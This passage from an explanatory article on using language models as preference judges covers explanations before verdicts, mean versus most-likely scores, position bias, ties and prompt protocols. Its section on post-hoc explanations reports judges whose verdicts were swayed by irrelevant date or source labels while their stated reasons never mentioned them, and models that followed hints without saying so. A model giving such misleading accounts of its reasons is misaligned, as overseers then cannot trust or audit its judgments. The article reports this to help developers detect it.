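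When the researchers forced the small models to output a verdict immediately, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. That is well below chance, so it picked the losing response in most pairs. A judge that only lacked room to reason should score near chance, so Prometheus may have handled the format badly.

The study is also limited because its judges date from 2024, its explanations were short, and it tested only one explanation prompt per format. Its findings don't conflict with the null result for explanations from He and colleagues, who had a 70-billion-parameter judge score two answers together. The closest equivalent in this study was GPT-4o in the same format, and explanations made almost no difference there either.

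### How an explanation narrows the judgment

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on everything before it. Before the judge has written anything about the short vitamin D answer, its probabilities for the score can reflect several considerations at once, such as the answer's directness and its lack of detail. If the judge starts by writing that the answer lacks detail, it then lists what is missing and may never mention the answer's directness, and the score has to fit what it has written.

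Wang and colleagues call this sharpening. A small example shows how it can change a label. Assume that each answer could prompt either of two explanations, and that each explanation leads to a definite score:

| Answer | Explanation | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | It lacks detail | 55% | 6 |
| Short | It is direct and correct | 45% | 9 |
| Long | It is thorough | 55% | 8 |
| Long | It is padded | 45% | 5 |

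Assume also that a judge that writes no explanation gives each score the probability in the table. The means are then

$$0.55 \times 6 + 0.45 \times 9 = 7.35 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.55 \times 8 + 0.45 \times 5 = 6.65$$

Without explanations, the short answer wins by 0.7, with a lot of doubt. If the judge writes the likelier explanation for each answer, the short answer gets a 6 and the long answer gets an 8, so the long answer wins by 2 with no doubt. Explanations can also turn a slight preference into a tie. If the short answer's likelier explanation were "direct and correct" and led to an 8, with a 45% chance of a 6, its mean would be 7.1, still ahead of the long answer. But after the explanations, both answers would get an 8.

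In statistical terms, the spread of a score $s$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z]\big)$$

Here $z$ is the explanation. The term before the plus sign is the uncertainty that remains once the judge has written a particular explanation, and the term after it is the disagreement between possible explanations. Writing one explanation removes that disagreement, which accounted for all of the spread in the example.

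Real judges' score distributions narrow in this way when the judges explain themselves. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its judgment distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale rescaled to 0–1 (about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original 1–9 scale). Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The spread shrank in every format that Wang and colleagues measured for these two judges.

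Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from narrowing, which removes information about slight preferences. The mean score uses that information, while the most likely score, or mode, ignores it. Removing explanations raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the mode. Averaged over the four judges, the gains were 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode. If the main problem were poor explanations misleading the judge outright, the mode should have suffered about as much as the mean.

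On MT-Bench, asking Llama for an explanation reduced ties between its most likely scores from 45% of pairs to 25%. But taking the mean of the wider score distributions it produced without an explanation was a better way to settle close pairs, and overall accuracy was 81.5% with that method, against 78.7% with explanations.

Whether to call the resulting errors label noise depends partly on how the judge chooses its words. In this experiment it always wrote the most likely next word, so it would repeat a wrong verdict on every run and look consistent. If it sampled its explanations at random, the short vitamin D answer in the example would win about 70% of the time and the long one 30%. Both methods have the same underlying weakness, because the label depends on whichever reason the judge happened to write, and that reason may differ from one pair to the next without favouring any quality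 overall.

Other kinds of intermediate work can lower accuracy too. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank six answers at once, either directly or after writing a verdict on every pair. On MT-Bench, the direct ranking was 86.8% accurate and the one with pairwise verdicts 83.7%. On RM-Bench, a set of pairs with subtle differences in content, the figures were 69.9% and 62.4%. However, the direct ranking depended more on the order in which the answers appeared.

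### The mean or the most likely score?

If the judgment distribution holds useful information, a developer should use the whole distribution instead of only its mode. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, formats, prompts and test sets.

For single-answer scoring, the mean's advantage over the mode came almost entirely from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. Llama's tied on 35%, and the mean was right on 69% of those. On the remaining pairs, the mean and mode were about equally accurate.

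A finer scale barely reduced ties when the mode, the judge's most likely score, was used as its judgment. When Wang and colleagues let the judges score from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, to 20%. One likely reason is that its scores cluster on round numbers. In GPT-4o's explained judgments on MT-Bench, multiples of 5 had an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for the numbers right next to them.

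The researchers also tried marking down answers that might be bad. They subtracted from each possible score a measure of how far the distribution extended below its mean, so an answer with some chance of scoring 2 lost more than one that was safely a 6. This added 0.4 points to GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench and 0.6 to Llama's.

He and colleagues got their best model from single most likely scores, not probability-weighted ones. This seems to contradict the results above, but they measured the trained model, and ties are never used as training pairs. We can estimate the effect of dropping ties from the tie rates. When Llama judged MT-Bench without explanations, it was right on about 90% of the pairs where its most likely scores differed, and the probability-weighted mean was right on 71% of the ties. With error rates of 10% and 29%, the signals are $1-2e = 0.80$ and $0.42$. Since $(0.42/0.80)^2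 \approx 0.28$, each label from a tie broken by the mean is worth roughly a quarter as much as a label from a clearer pair, if the errors are random.

Dropping the ties may therefore be better for a developer who needs a fixed number of pairs and has plenty of answers to choose from, but one who needs a label for every pair should use the mean.

### Clamping overconfident labels

Bai and colleagues found the same narrowing in 2022, while developing Constitutional AI. Without an explanation, their judge gave fairly well calibrated probabilities, meaning that verdicts to which it assigned a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Explanations made the larger judges clearly more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. But the judge usually stated in its explanation which reply was better, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1.

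To fix this, they clamped the labels, so a probability above 60% became 60% and one below 40% became 40%. Clamping to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, but the 40% to 60% range helped more. Without clamping, the trained model learned to give more extreme replies.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how strong this correction is. To match a label of 99%, a reward model has to learn a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

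For a label of 60%, the gap is about 0.4, so clamping keeps the target for any single pair at or below that, however certain the explanation sounded.

Clamping limits the damage from false confidence but doesn't restore the differences in confidence that the explanation removed. Two pairs that the judge would have called at 55% and 95% may both reach 99% after an explanation, and clamping then sets both to 60%. Clamping also keeps the same winner, even when the judge is wrong, so it has no effect on a method like standard DPO, which uses only the winner. Bai and colleagues got a small further gain in accuracy by sampling five explanations and averaging the probabilities. The formula for the spread would suggest this result, since using several explanations brings back some of the disagreement between them.

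Asking a judge to explain itself can make its labels more accurate but less well calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the winner on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3%. To check calibration, they compared its probabilities with the share of people who had voted for each answer, including pairs on which people disagreed. Explanations raised the mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.136. Labels produced without explanations might therefore be better for a reward model trained on probabilities, despite their lower accuracy.

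The spread of an unexplained judgment also correlates weakly with disagreement between people. For GPT-4o's single-answer scores, the spread's correlation with division among human voters was 0.24 without an explanation and 0.21 with one. For Llama, the correlation was higher with explanations, so narrowing the spread doesn't always remove this information.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

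Having to explain a verdict may also change which qualities decide it. Psychologists have looked for this effect in people. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a well-known experiment in which people tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked them. Half of them wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before giving their ratings.

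In a study of 49 students, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found in *Thinking too much* that students who analysed their reasons gave ratings that agreed less with expert ratings. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

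Wilson and Schooler propose a separate mechanism for each task. Giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, which then guide the choice. It is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say why it tastes good. Evaluating many attributes can make people's judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike. In preference labelling terms, giving lumpiness too much weight is a criterion shift. The moderation effect is closer to what happens when two very different answers get nearly the same number of yeses on a checklist.

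Expert opinion is a debatable standard for taste, since a student who likes lumpy jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons might produce better-informed attitudes, but argue that it can still do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences without doing so. The case for bare prompts depends on the same assumption about AI judges.

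*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reasoning first makes language models less accurate on tasks where thinking aloud makes people worse. In one task, a model was given 15 invented words built by hidden rules and had to say whether a new word followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six of the eight other models tested on this task also did worse with reasoning, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. The remaining model, o1-preview, always reasons, and it did worse than GPT-4o did without reasoning.

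Another task is more relevant to criterion shift. Models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour predicted it every time. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes to get every label right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned before each guess. Liu and colleagues think reasoning made it rely on the simple 80% rule and neglect the correct answers it had already been shown. A judge could similarly rely on a general reason such as "more detailed" and neglect an unusual but decisive feature of an answer.

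But when the researchers gave models something like a preference task, explanations mostly helped. A model read descriptions of four apartments and chose the best. When one was clearly better, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 87%. When the best two were close, Claude still gained 12 points but GPT-4o lost 2. (Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, because it often failed to give an answer at all.)

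The apartment task favours explanations by design. GPT-4o had rated the effect of each feature on an average tenant, and the best apartment was the one with the highest average rating, so listing the features and adding up their ratings is the right method. A user's preference between two chat answers might not be a sum of features that the judge can name, and the experiment did not test that case.

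Later work is also mixed. *BrainBench*, a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models interpret what people meant in social situations but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first intuition about physics. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) reports that longer deliberation was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Ambiguous questions led the models to search too widely and make unhelpful corrections, and limiting the length of their reasoning reduced the problem.

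Whether reasoning helps a judge seems to depend on whether the verdict requires checking something. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and found that reasoning helped with mathematics and code, where the judge had to verify steps. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and it did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. Case studies can't show how often this harm occurs, but the jam experiment gives reason to expect this kind of error.

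*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers some evidence in favour of explanations. The researchers checked whether the answer that scored higher in separate runs also won when the judge saw both answers together. Removing explanations made most judges less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. This doesn't contradict the finding about scores, since a judge can be consistent and wrong. Reasoning first may also help models specially trained to reason. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen 3 judges did better when they did so.

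### Before the verdict or after it

AI judges often explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge in *CALM* (2026), for example, writes one sentence of reasons and then its scores. A developer can also ask for the verdict first. A language model's later words can't change what it has already written, so an explanation after the verdict can't correct a hasty one. Asking for that explanation can affect the judgment distribution only by changing the prompt.

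Some evidence from people suggests that the order of explaining and judging matters. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird in which people saw two contradictory statements and explained how both could be true. Those who wrote the explanation first were worse at recognising the contradiction than those who judged first. Wang and colleagues tested only explanations given before the verdict, so we can't tell from their results whether the order matters for AI judges.

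An explanation given after the verdict might still be useful for auditing, because it could show a developer what the judge had rewarded. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether it does. The researchers took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and attached labels that should not have mattered. One label gave the text's date, as 1950 or 2025, and another its source, such as a human or a language model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better text in each pair and then gave a brief reason.

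On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. After the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. Gemini did so 58% of the time before the swap and 42% after. On the stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% after the swap. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

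The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. Yet the labels changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, and a developer would have found no sign of this in the reasons given for those verdicts. Most of the verdicts would probably have been the same without the labels, and a date is sometimes relevant, since an answer from 1950 could well be out of date.

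Asking the judge to explain itself before giving its verdict doesn't guarantee an honest explanation either. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models reasoned before answering, followed a hint in the prompt, and rarely mentioned it. So a developer can't use explanations to rule out a criterion shift. Swapping the labels, as in this experiment, is a more reliable test because it shows what changes the verdict, whatever reasons the judge gives.

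Wang and colleagues suggest that developers who want both a full judgment distribution and readable reasons record the distribution first, then have the judge write a separate explanation for each verdict it might have given. Developers would then have arguments for more than one side, along with probabilities showing how the judge leaned. Wang and colleagues did not test the idea.

### When the judge reads the answerer's reasoning

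Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before their answer, and a developer has to decide whether to show it to the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, with and without seeing the reasoning that produced them. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own.

In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table shows how the judges' errors changed when they could also read the model's reasoning. The published figures have been converted into shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers.

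| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning persuaded the weak judge, which then accepted nearly every answer. DeepSeek and Claude gained the most from the reasoning. They used it to catch errors, and their overall accuracy rose by 13 and 8 points. But they also rejected too many correct answers. Claude rejected almost half of them, probably because an answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it has flaws. The reasoning could also persuade strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

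To find out what the judges responded to, Tu and colleagues kept the answers the same but inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With the sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Similar sentences at the end lowered the rates only to 86.0% and 39.2%. So the judges were reacting strongly to how smoothly the reasoning read, especially at the beginning.

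Some of this effect might cancel in a preference pair, since a judge that becomes more lenient towards both answers may still rank them correctly if their reasoning is equally fluent. The danger is greatest when only one answer includes its reasoning, or when one model writes more convincing reasoning. Fluency then acts like the bonus $b$ in the formula for a criterion shift, and training on the labels could teach a model to sound convincing. For a weak judge, it is safer to remove the reasoning from both answers before labelling.

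## Is it better to score answers one at a time, and does averaging help?

In experiments by He and colleagues, scoring answers one at a time produced better models than pairwise labels did, and they suspected that a second answer overloads the judge. Other experiments suggest instead that seeing two answers together makes a judge react more strongly to differences between them, including differences in tone and position that are unrelated to quality.

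### What a second answer changes

Suppose two long answers about vitamin D are almost identical, but one gives the safe daily limit as 4,000 units and the other as 40,000. A judge that reads them separately may overlook the figure and give both an 8. If it reads them together, it is more likely to notice the mismatch and consider which number is right.

Now suppose both answers give the correct limit, and one just sounds more confident. In separate runs both may again get an 8, which is fair this time. If the AI labeler compares them side by side, it can only choose based on how confident they sound.

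Comparing answers directly also spares the judge from having to keep a steady scale, but this matters less for preference pairs than it might seem. Write the score of answer $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + c + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q_i$ is its quality, $c$ is how generous the judge is on this request, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Both answers respond to the same request, so $c$ cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. It does no harm if the judge is generous about medical questions and strict about poems. Random error in the individual scores does do harm, and so does a scale too coarse to register a small difference.

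### Which format finds the better answer?

In Wang and colleagues' results, whether pairwise labels are less accurate than separate scores depends on the judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was most accurate when it named the winner, while the three small judges did best when they scored each answer separately. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o again did better when it saw both answers, but the small judges were split, and Mistral-7B gained 6 points from seeing both.

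Neither format has a clear advantage with human annotators. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students per pair. Each student rated the answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better one or stated no preference. The two students agreed on 54% of pairs when the researchers inferred each student's preference from the ratings, and on 59% when the students chose directly.

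The same student's ratings and direct choices gave the same result on only 60% of pairs, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing directly. On 28% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and on 12% the two formats picked opposite winners. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. No student did the same task twice, so some of the mismatch could also be ordinary inconsistency.

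AI judges' preferences also depend on whether they score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* used an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from a single model. GPT-5-Chat's separate scores matched its pairwise verdicts on 78% of the easy pairs and 42% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 69% and 33%. Ties probably explain part of the drop, since equal scores can't match a verdict that names a winner.

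### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how easily irrelevant features sway pairwise judgments and separate scores. They recorded which answer a judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering without changing the facts. The judge then judged both answers again. Averaged over four open judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise judging and 9% with separate scores. Larger judges were no more resistant, with pairwise preferences flipping in 38% of cases for Llama 3.3 70B and 33% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

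A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also have a low flip rate. To rule this out, the researchers used requests with three formatting rules that a program could check, and told the judges to consider only the formatting. When one answer broke some of the rules, the judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored each separately. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed. So the judges that scored answers separately were still sensitive to the quality they were supposed to measure.

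In the earlier formula for a criterion shift, showing both answers together seems to increase the style bonus $b$. Whether this is an error depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Hosking and colleagues found that people also rate assertive answers more highly, so a pairwise judge could be worse at checking instructions and still match people's votes well. Tripathi and colleagues did not compare their judges' labels with votes, and they used only open models from 2024 as judges.

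### Current judges still reverse their verdicts

Scoring answers one at a time keeps a judge from preferring the answer that comes first, as even recent judges sometimes do when they compare two. Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers for 16 judges, including frontier models from the spring of 2026. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of the harder JudgeBench items. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so these rates may not apply to judges that reason first.

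Reversals can come from label noise or from position bias, and a simple calculation in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) can sometimes tell them apart. Suppose a judge has a favourite answer and picks it with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. The two runs then produce different winners with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability $q$ produces different winners whenever it picks the same position twice, with probability

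$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

A Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts when the answers swapped positions, which is too many for random error alone. If it chose only by position, it picked its preferred position about 88% of the time ($q \approx 0.88$).

Below 50%, the direction of the reversals is more informative, because random error should make the judge pick the first position twice about as often as the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position twice in 795 comparisons of news summaries, and that position was the second in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced. But Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards one position by only 4 percentage points on MT-Bench, so position bias seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

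*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the layout of a prompt can matter. The study compared summaries of about equal length for 200 science articles, placing the article either before or after the two summaries. The table shows how often each judge, when it had to name a winner, picked the same position in both orders of the summaries.

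| Judge | Article first: 1st twice | Article first: 2nd twice | Article last: 1st twice | Article last: 2nd twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. These rates are high partly because the summaries were so similar, but the pairs on which a judge reversed its verdict were hardly more alike than the ones it judged consistently. Zarei and colleagues think judges choose by position when they have to pick one summary and can't find a clear difference in quality.

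The harm from position bias depends on how the answers are ordered within each pair. Suppose a judge chooses by position on 30% of pairs. If it sees each pair once, with the answers in random order, about half of those labels are wrong, which adds random errors to about 15% of the data. If one model's answers always come first, the same bias consistently favors or disfavors that model.

### Most circular preferences come from order effects

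Scoring answers separately always produces a consistent ranking, because numbers have an order. Pairwise verdicts can be circular: a judge may pick A over B for its detail, B over C for its accuracy, and C over A for its brevity. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent these cycles because it gives each answer a single reward. Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 10.8% of samples from UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B as the judge and in 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.

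*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* seems at first to show a bigger problem. The researchers collected 30 verdicts for each question by having each of the 15 possible pairs of answers judged in both orders. They then counted how many verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking. On the hard set, the count ranged from 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

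But a pair with conflicting verdicts in the two orders already needs at least one change. Gemini had such conflicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, which leaves only about 0.3 further changes. The same subtraction leaves less than one change per question for all 13 judges. The students who did the same task needed 6.5 changes, 1.5 of them beyond the conflicts between orders. (Different students judged the two orders, so their figures also include disagreement between people.)

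Zarei and colleagues looked directly at sets of three summaries where a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets were circular. The estimate is rough because only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets met that condition, depending on the judge and layout. Still, both results suggest that a developer who removes order-dependent verdicts will have few circular preferences left.

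Showing more than two answers adds another source of inconsistency. Tripathi and colleagues asked judges to rank three answers, then replaced one of them. This reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. The original UltraFeedback protocol, which put four answers in one prompt, may have had a similar problem.

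### Ties change which pairs reach training

Suppose a judge separately scores four answers to the same request. For each answer, the table shows the probability-weighted mean of the judge's possible scores and its most likely whole-number score.

| Answer | Mean | Most likely score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 7 |
| B | 7.1 | 7 |
| C | 6.6 | 7 |
| D | 5.2 | 5 |

The four answers form six pairs. With whole-number scores, three pairs are ties and drop out, and D is the rejected answer in the other three. With mean scores, all six pairs have a winner, including A over B by 0.3 and B over C by 0.5. From the whole-number scores, the model learns to avoid answers like D but learns nothing about the differences between A, B and C. The mean scores supply that information, but half of the pairs are now decided by small margins.

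Whole-number scores don't always filter out small differences. If a judge puts 55% on a 7 and 45% on a 6 for one answer, and the reverse for another, the answers' mean scores differ by just 0.1, but their most likely scores differ by a full point.

Pairwise judges rarely declare ties, even when the prompt allows them. When Tripathi and colleagues presented answers that followed the formatting rules equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise verdicts tied in only 2% to 7%. Each winner picked where a tie was right can become a training pair whose label depends on style or position. This may partly explain why separate scores trained better models in He and colleagues' experiment. Their pairwise judges gave scores instead of naming a winner, but averaging those scores over both orders can still put one of two tied answers half a point ahead.

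Zarei and colleagues found that adding a tie option alone increased inconsistency in six of eight settings, because judges often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. A longer protocol worked better. Judges assessed one criterion at a time, wrote an analysis before each comparison, and could call a tie. This reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with the same criterion-by-criterion method without the analysis or the tie option. However, judges called many ties, and they named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not check whether people would also have considered the tied summaries equal.

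### Three kinds of averaging

"Averaging" can mean three different operations, which deal with different errors.

Averaging the verdicts from several runs of the same prompt reduces label noise but not criterion shift.

Averaging over both orders cancels position bias but can also hide how much position affected the judge. A judge that gives answer A a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.15 in the other averages 0.55, and so does a judge that gives 0.56 and 0.54. The first judge is mostly following position, while the second has a slight, steady preference for A. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore keeps verdicts that change with the order as a separate category. A developer building a preference dataset could use the same check to discard pairs whose verdicts change.

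Taking the mean of one judgment distribution needs only a single run. If the judge writes no explanation, this mean is the value that the average of sampled scores would approach as the number of samples grows, and it takes far less computation than drawing those samples.

### When averaging explanations made labels worse

Lee and colleagues tested the first kind of averaging on their summary pairs. They sampled 16 explanations for each order, recorded the judge's preference after each one, and averaged them. They repeated this at several temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is. The baseline was one explanation at temperature 0, where the judge always writes its most likely next word.

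| Explanations | Temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

The temperature is the likely cause. Averaging 4 explanations instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, so little of the error at a given temperature came from having too few samples. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produces worse explanations. In one of their examples, a post describes adopted kittens with a parasite, and only the first summary names the disease. The explanation written at temperature 1.0 wrongly attributed this detail to the second summary. Averaging can't help much if many of the explanations contain mistakes that favor the wrong summary.

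The experiment did not test a single explanation at a higher temperature, so averaging several may well be better than using just one at that temperature. Bai and colleagues gained slightly from averaging five explanations. The 78.0% baseline already averages over both orders of the two summaries and uses the judge's probabilities for them, so it is not evidence against averaging in general.

### Why the mean can be more accurate and still train a worse model

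The harder conflict is between Wang and colleagues, who found the mean score more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, and He and colleagues, whose best model came from single most likely scores. Differences between the judges are unlikely to explain this, because the mean was more accurate for all four of Wang's judges on both RewardBench and MT-Bench when they scored single answers without explanations. He and colleagues also used a bare prompt to score single answers, and the mean should help most in that setting, which makes their result harder to explain.

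The yardsticks offer a better explanation, because a tie earns half a point in Wang and colleagues' test but never reaches training. The mean was right on 72% of the 17% of RewardBench pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, which added about

$$0.17 \times (0.72-0.50) \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the mean's 4-point lead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points.

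Without the ties, GPT-4o's most likely scores are right on about 91% of the remaining pairs, compared with 88% for the mean on all pairs. For Llama, the figures are about 84% and 79%. So whole-number scores can produce a cleaner dataset simply by leaving out the difficult pairs.

Pair selection may therefore be why He and colleagues' averaged and probability-weighted scores trained worse models. If so, a developer can keep the mean's extra information by setting a minimum gap between the means of paired answers. In the example with four answers, a minimum gap of 1 selects the same three pairs as the whole-number scores.

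## When do elaborate protocols produce better labels?

An elaborate protocol can clearly improve labels when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem or a rule it could not have guessed. It can also help by making the judge do some work before answering. The evidence shows that simpler protocols are not always better, but the gains from elaborate ones are smaller and less certain when the label is a matter of taste.

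### The short prompt that beat the long ones

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 labelling protocols on 25 open models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each model picked the better of two answers, in both orders, and the researchers measured how often its choices matched human labels. They used 100 ordinary and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, 200 chat comparisons from MT-Bench, and 411 pairs of article summaries written to a user's specification (InstruSum). In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks more impressive.

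Their baseline prompt has the judge give only a verdict, but it contains three rules. The judge should first consider how precisely an answer carries out the request, count doing more or less than requested as a fault, and avoid bias, for example from the order of the answers.

The team first compared this baseline with the prompts of three public benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

| Prompt | Average | MT-Bench | InstruSum | LLMBar, adversarial | LLMBar, ordinary |
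|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, three rules | 85.7% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 84.5% | 97.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 83.2% | 75.4% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| WildBench | 82.2% | 84.0% | 73.7% | 75.5% | 95.5% |
| AlpacaEval | 81.1% | 83.7% | 76.5% | 70.2% | 94.0% |

Liu, Shi and colleagues concluded that the complex design of the benchmark prompts doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate. That fits the results for Arena-Hard and WildBench, whose prompts require a written analysis. But AlpacaEval's prompt, which had the lowest average accuracy, is short. It asks which output is best from a human perspective, without giving rules or asking for an explanation.

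The criteria in the prompts explain the table better than the prompts' length does. The short prompt comes from the LLMBar paper, and its rules describe the criteria behind LLMBar's labels. For example, one adversarial request is to name an animal that people commonly keep as a pet. One answer names dogs, and the other lists dogs, cats and fish. The rule against giving more than the request asked for favors the first answer, while a judge without that rule might well prefer the longer list.

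On MT-Bench, where graduate students labeled the chat answers, GPT-4o did better with all three of the other prompts. The lead is only seven or eight comparisons out of 200, so it could be chance. Averaged over the 25 open models, Arena-Hard's prompt raised the MT-Bench score by 1.4 points, and WildBench's prompt did not raise it. The prompt that beat the elaborate ones was itself a small set of guidelines, and it did best where those guidelines matched the labels.

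### Some additions help, and others do damage in different ways

In the main experiment, Liu, Shi and colleagues compared the short prompt with 14 alternatives. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 open models for some of these alternatives.

| Protocol | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
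| Brief explanation first | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Up to three questions about the request | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Judge's own answer as a reference | 76.2% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o's answer as a reference | 76.7% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Separate analysis of each answer, then a verdict | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| One aspect of quality per call | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
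| All aspects in one call | 69.6% | 40.8% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
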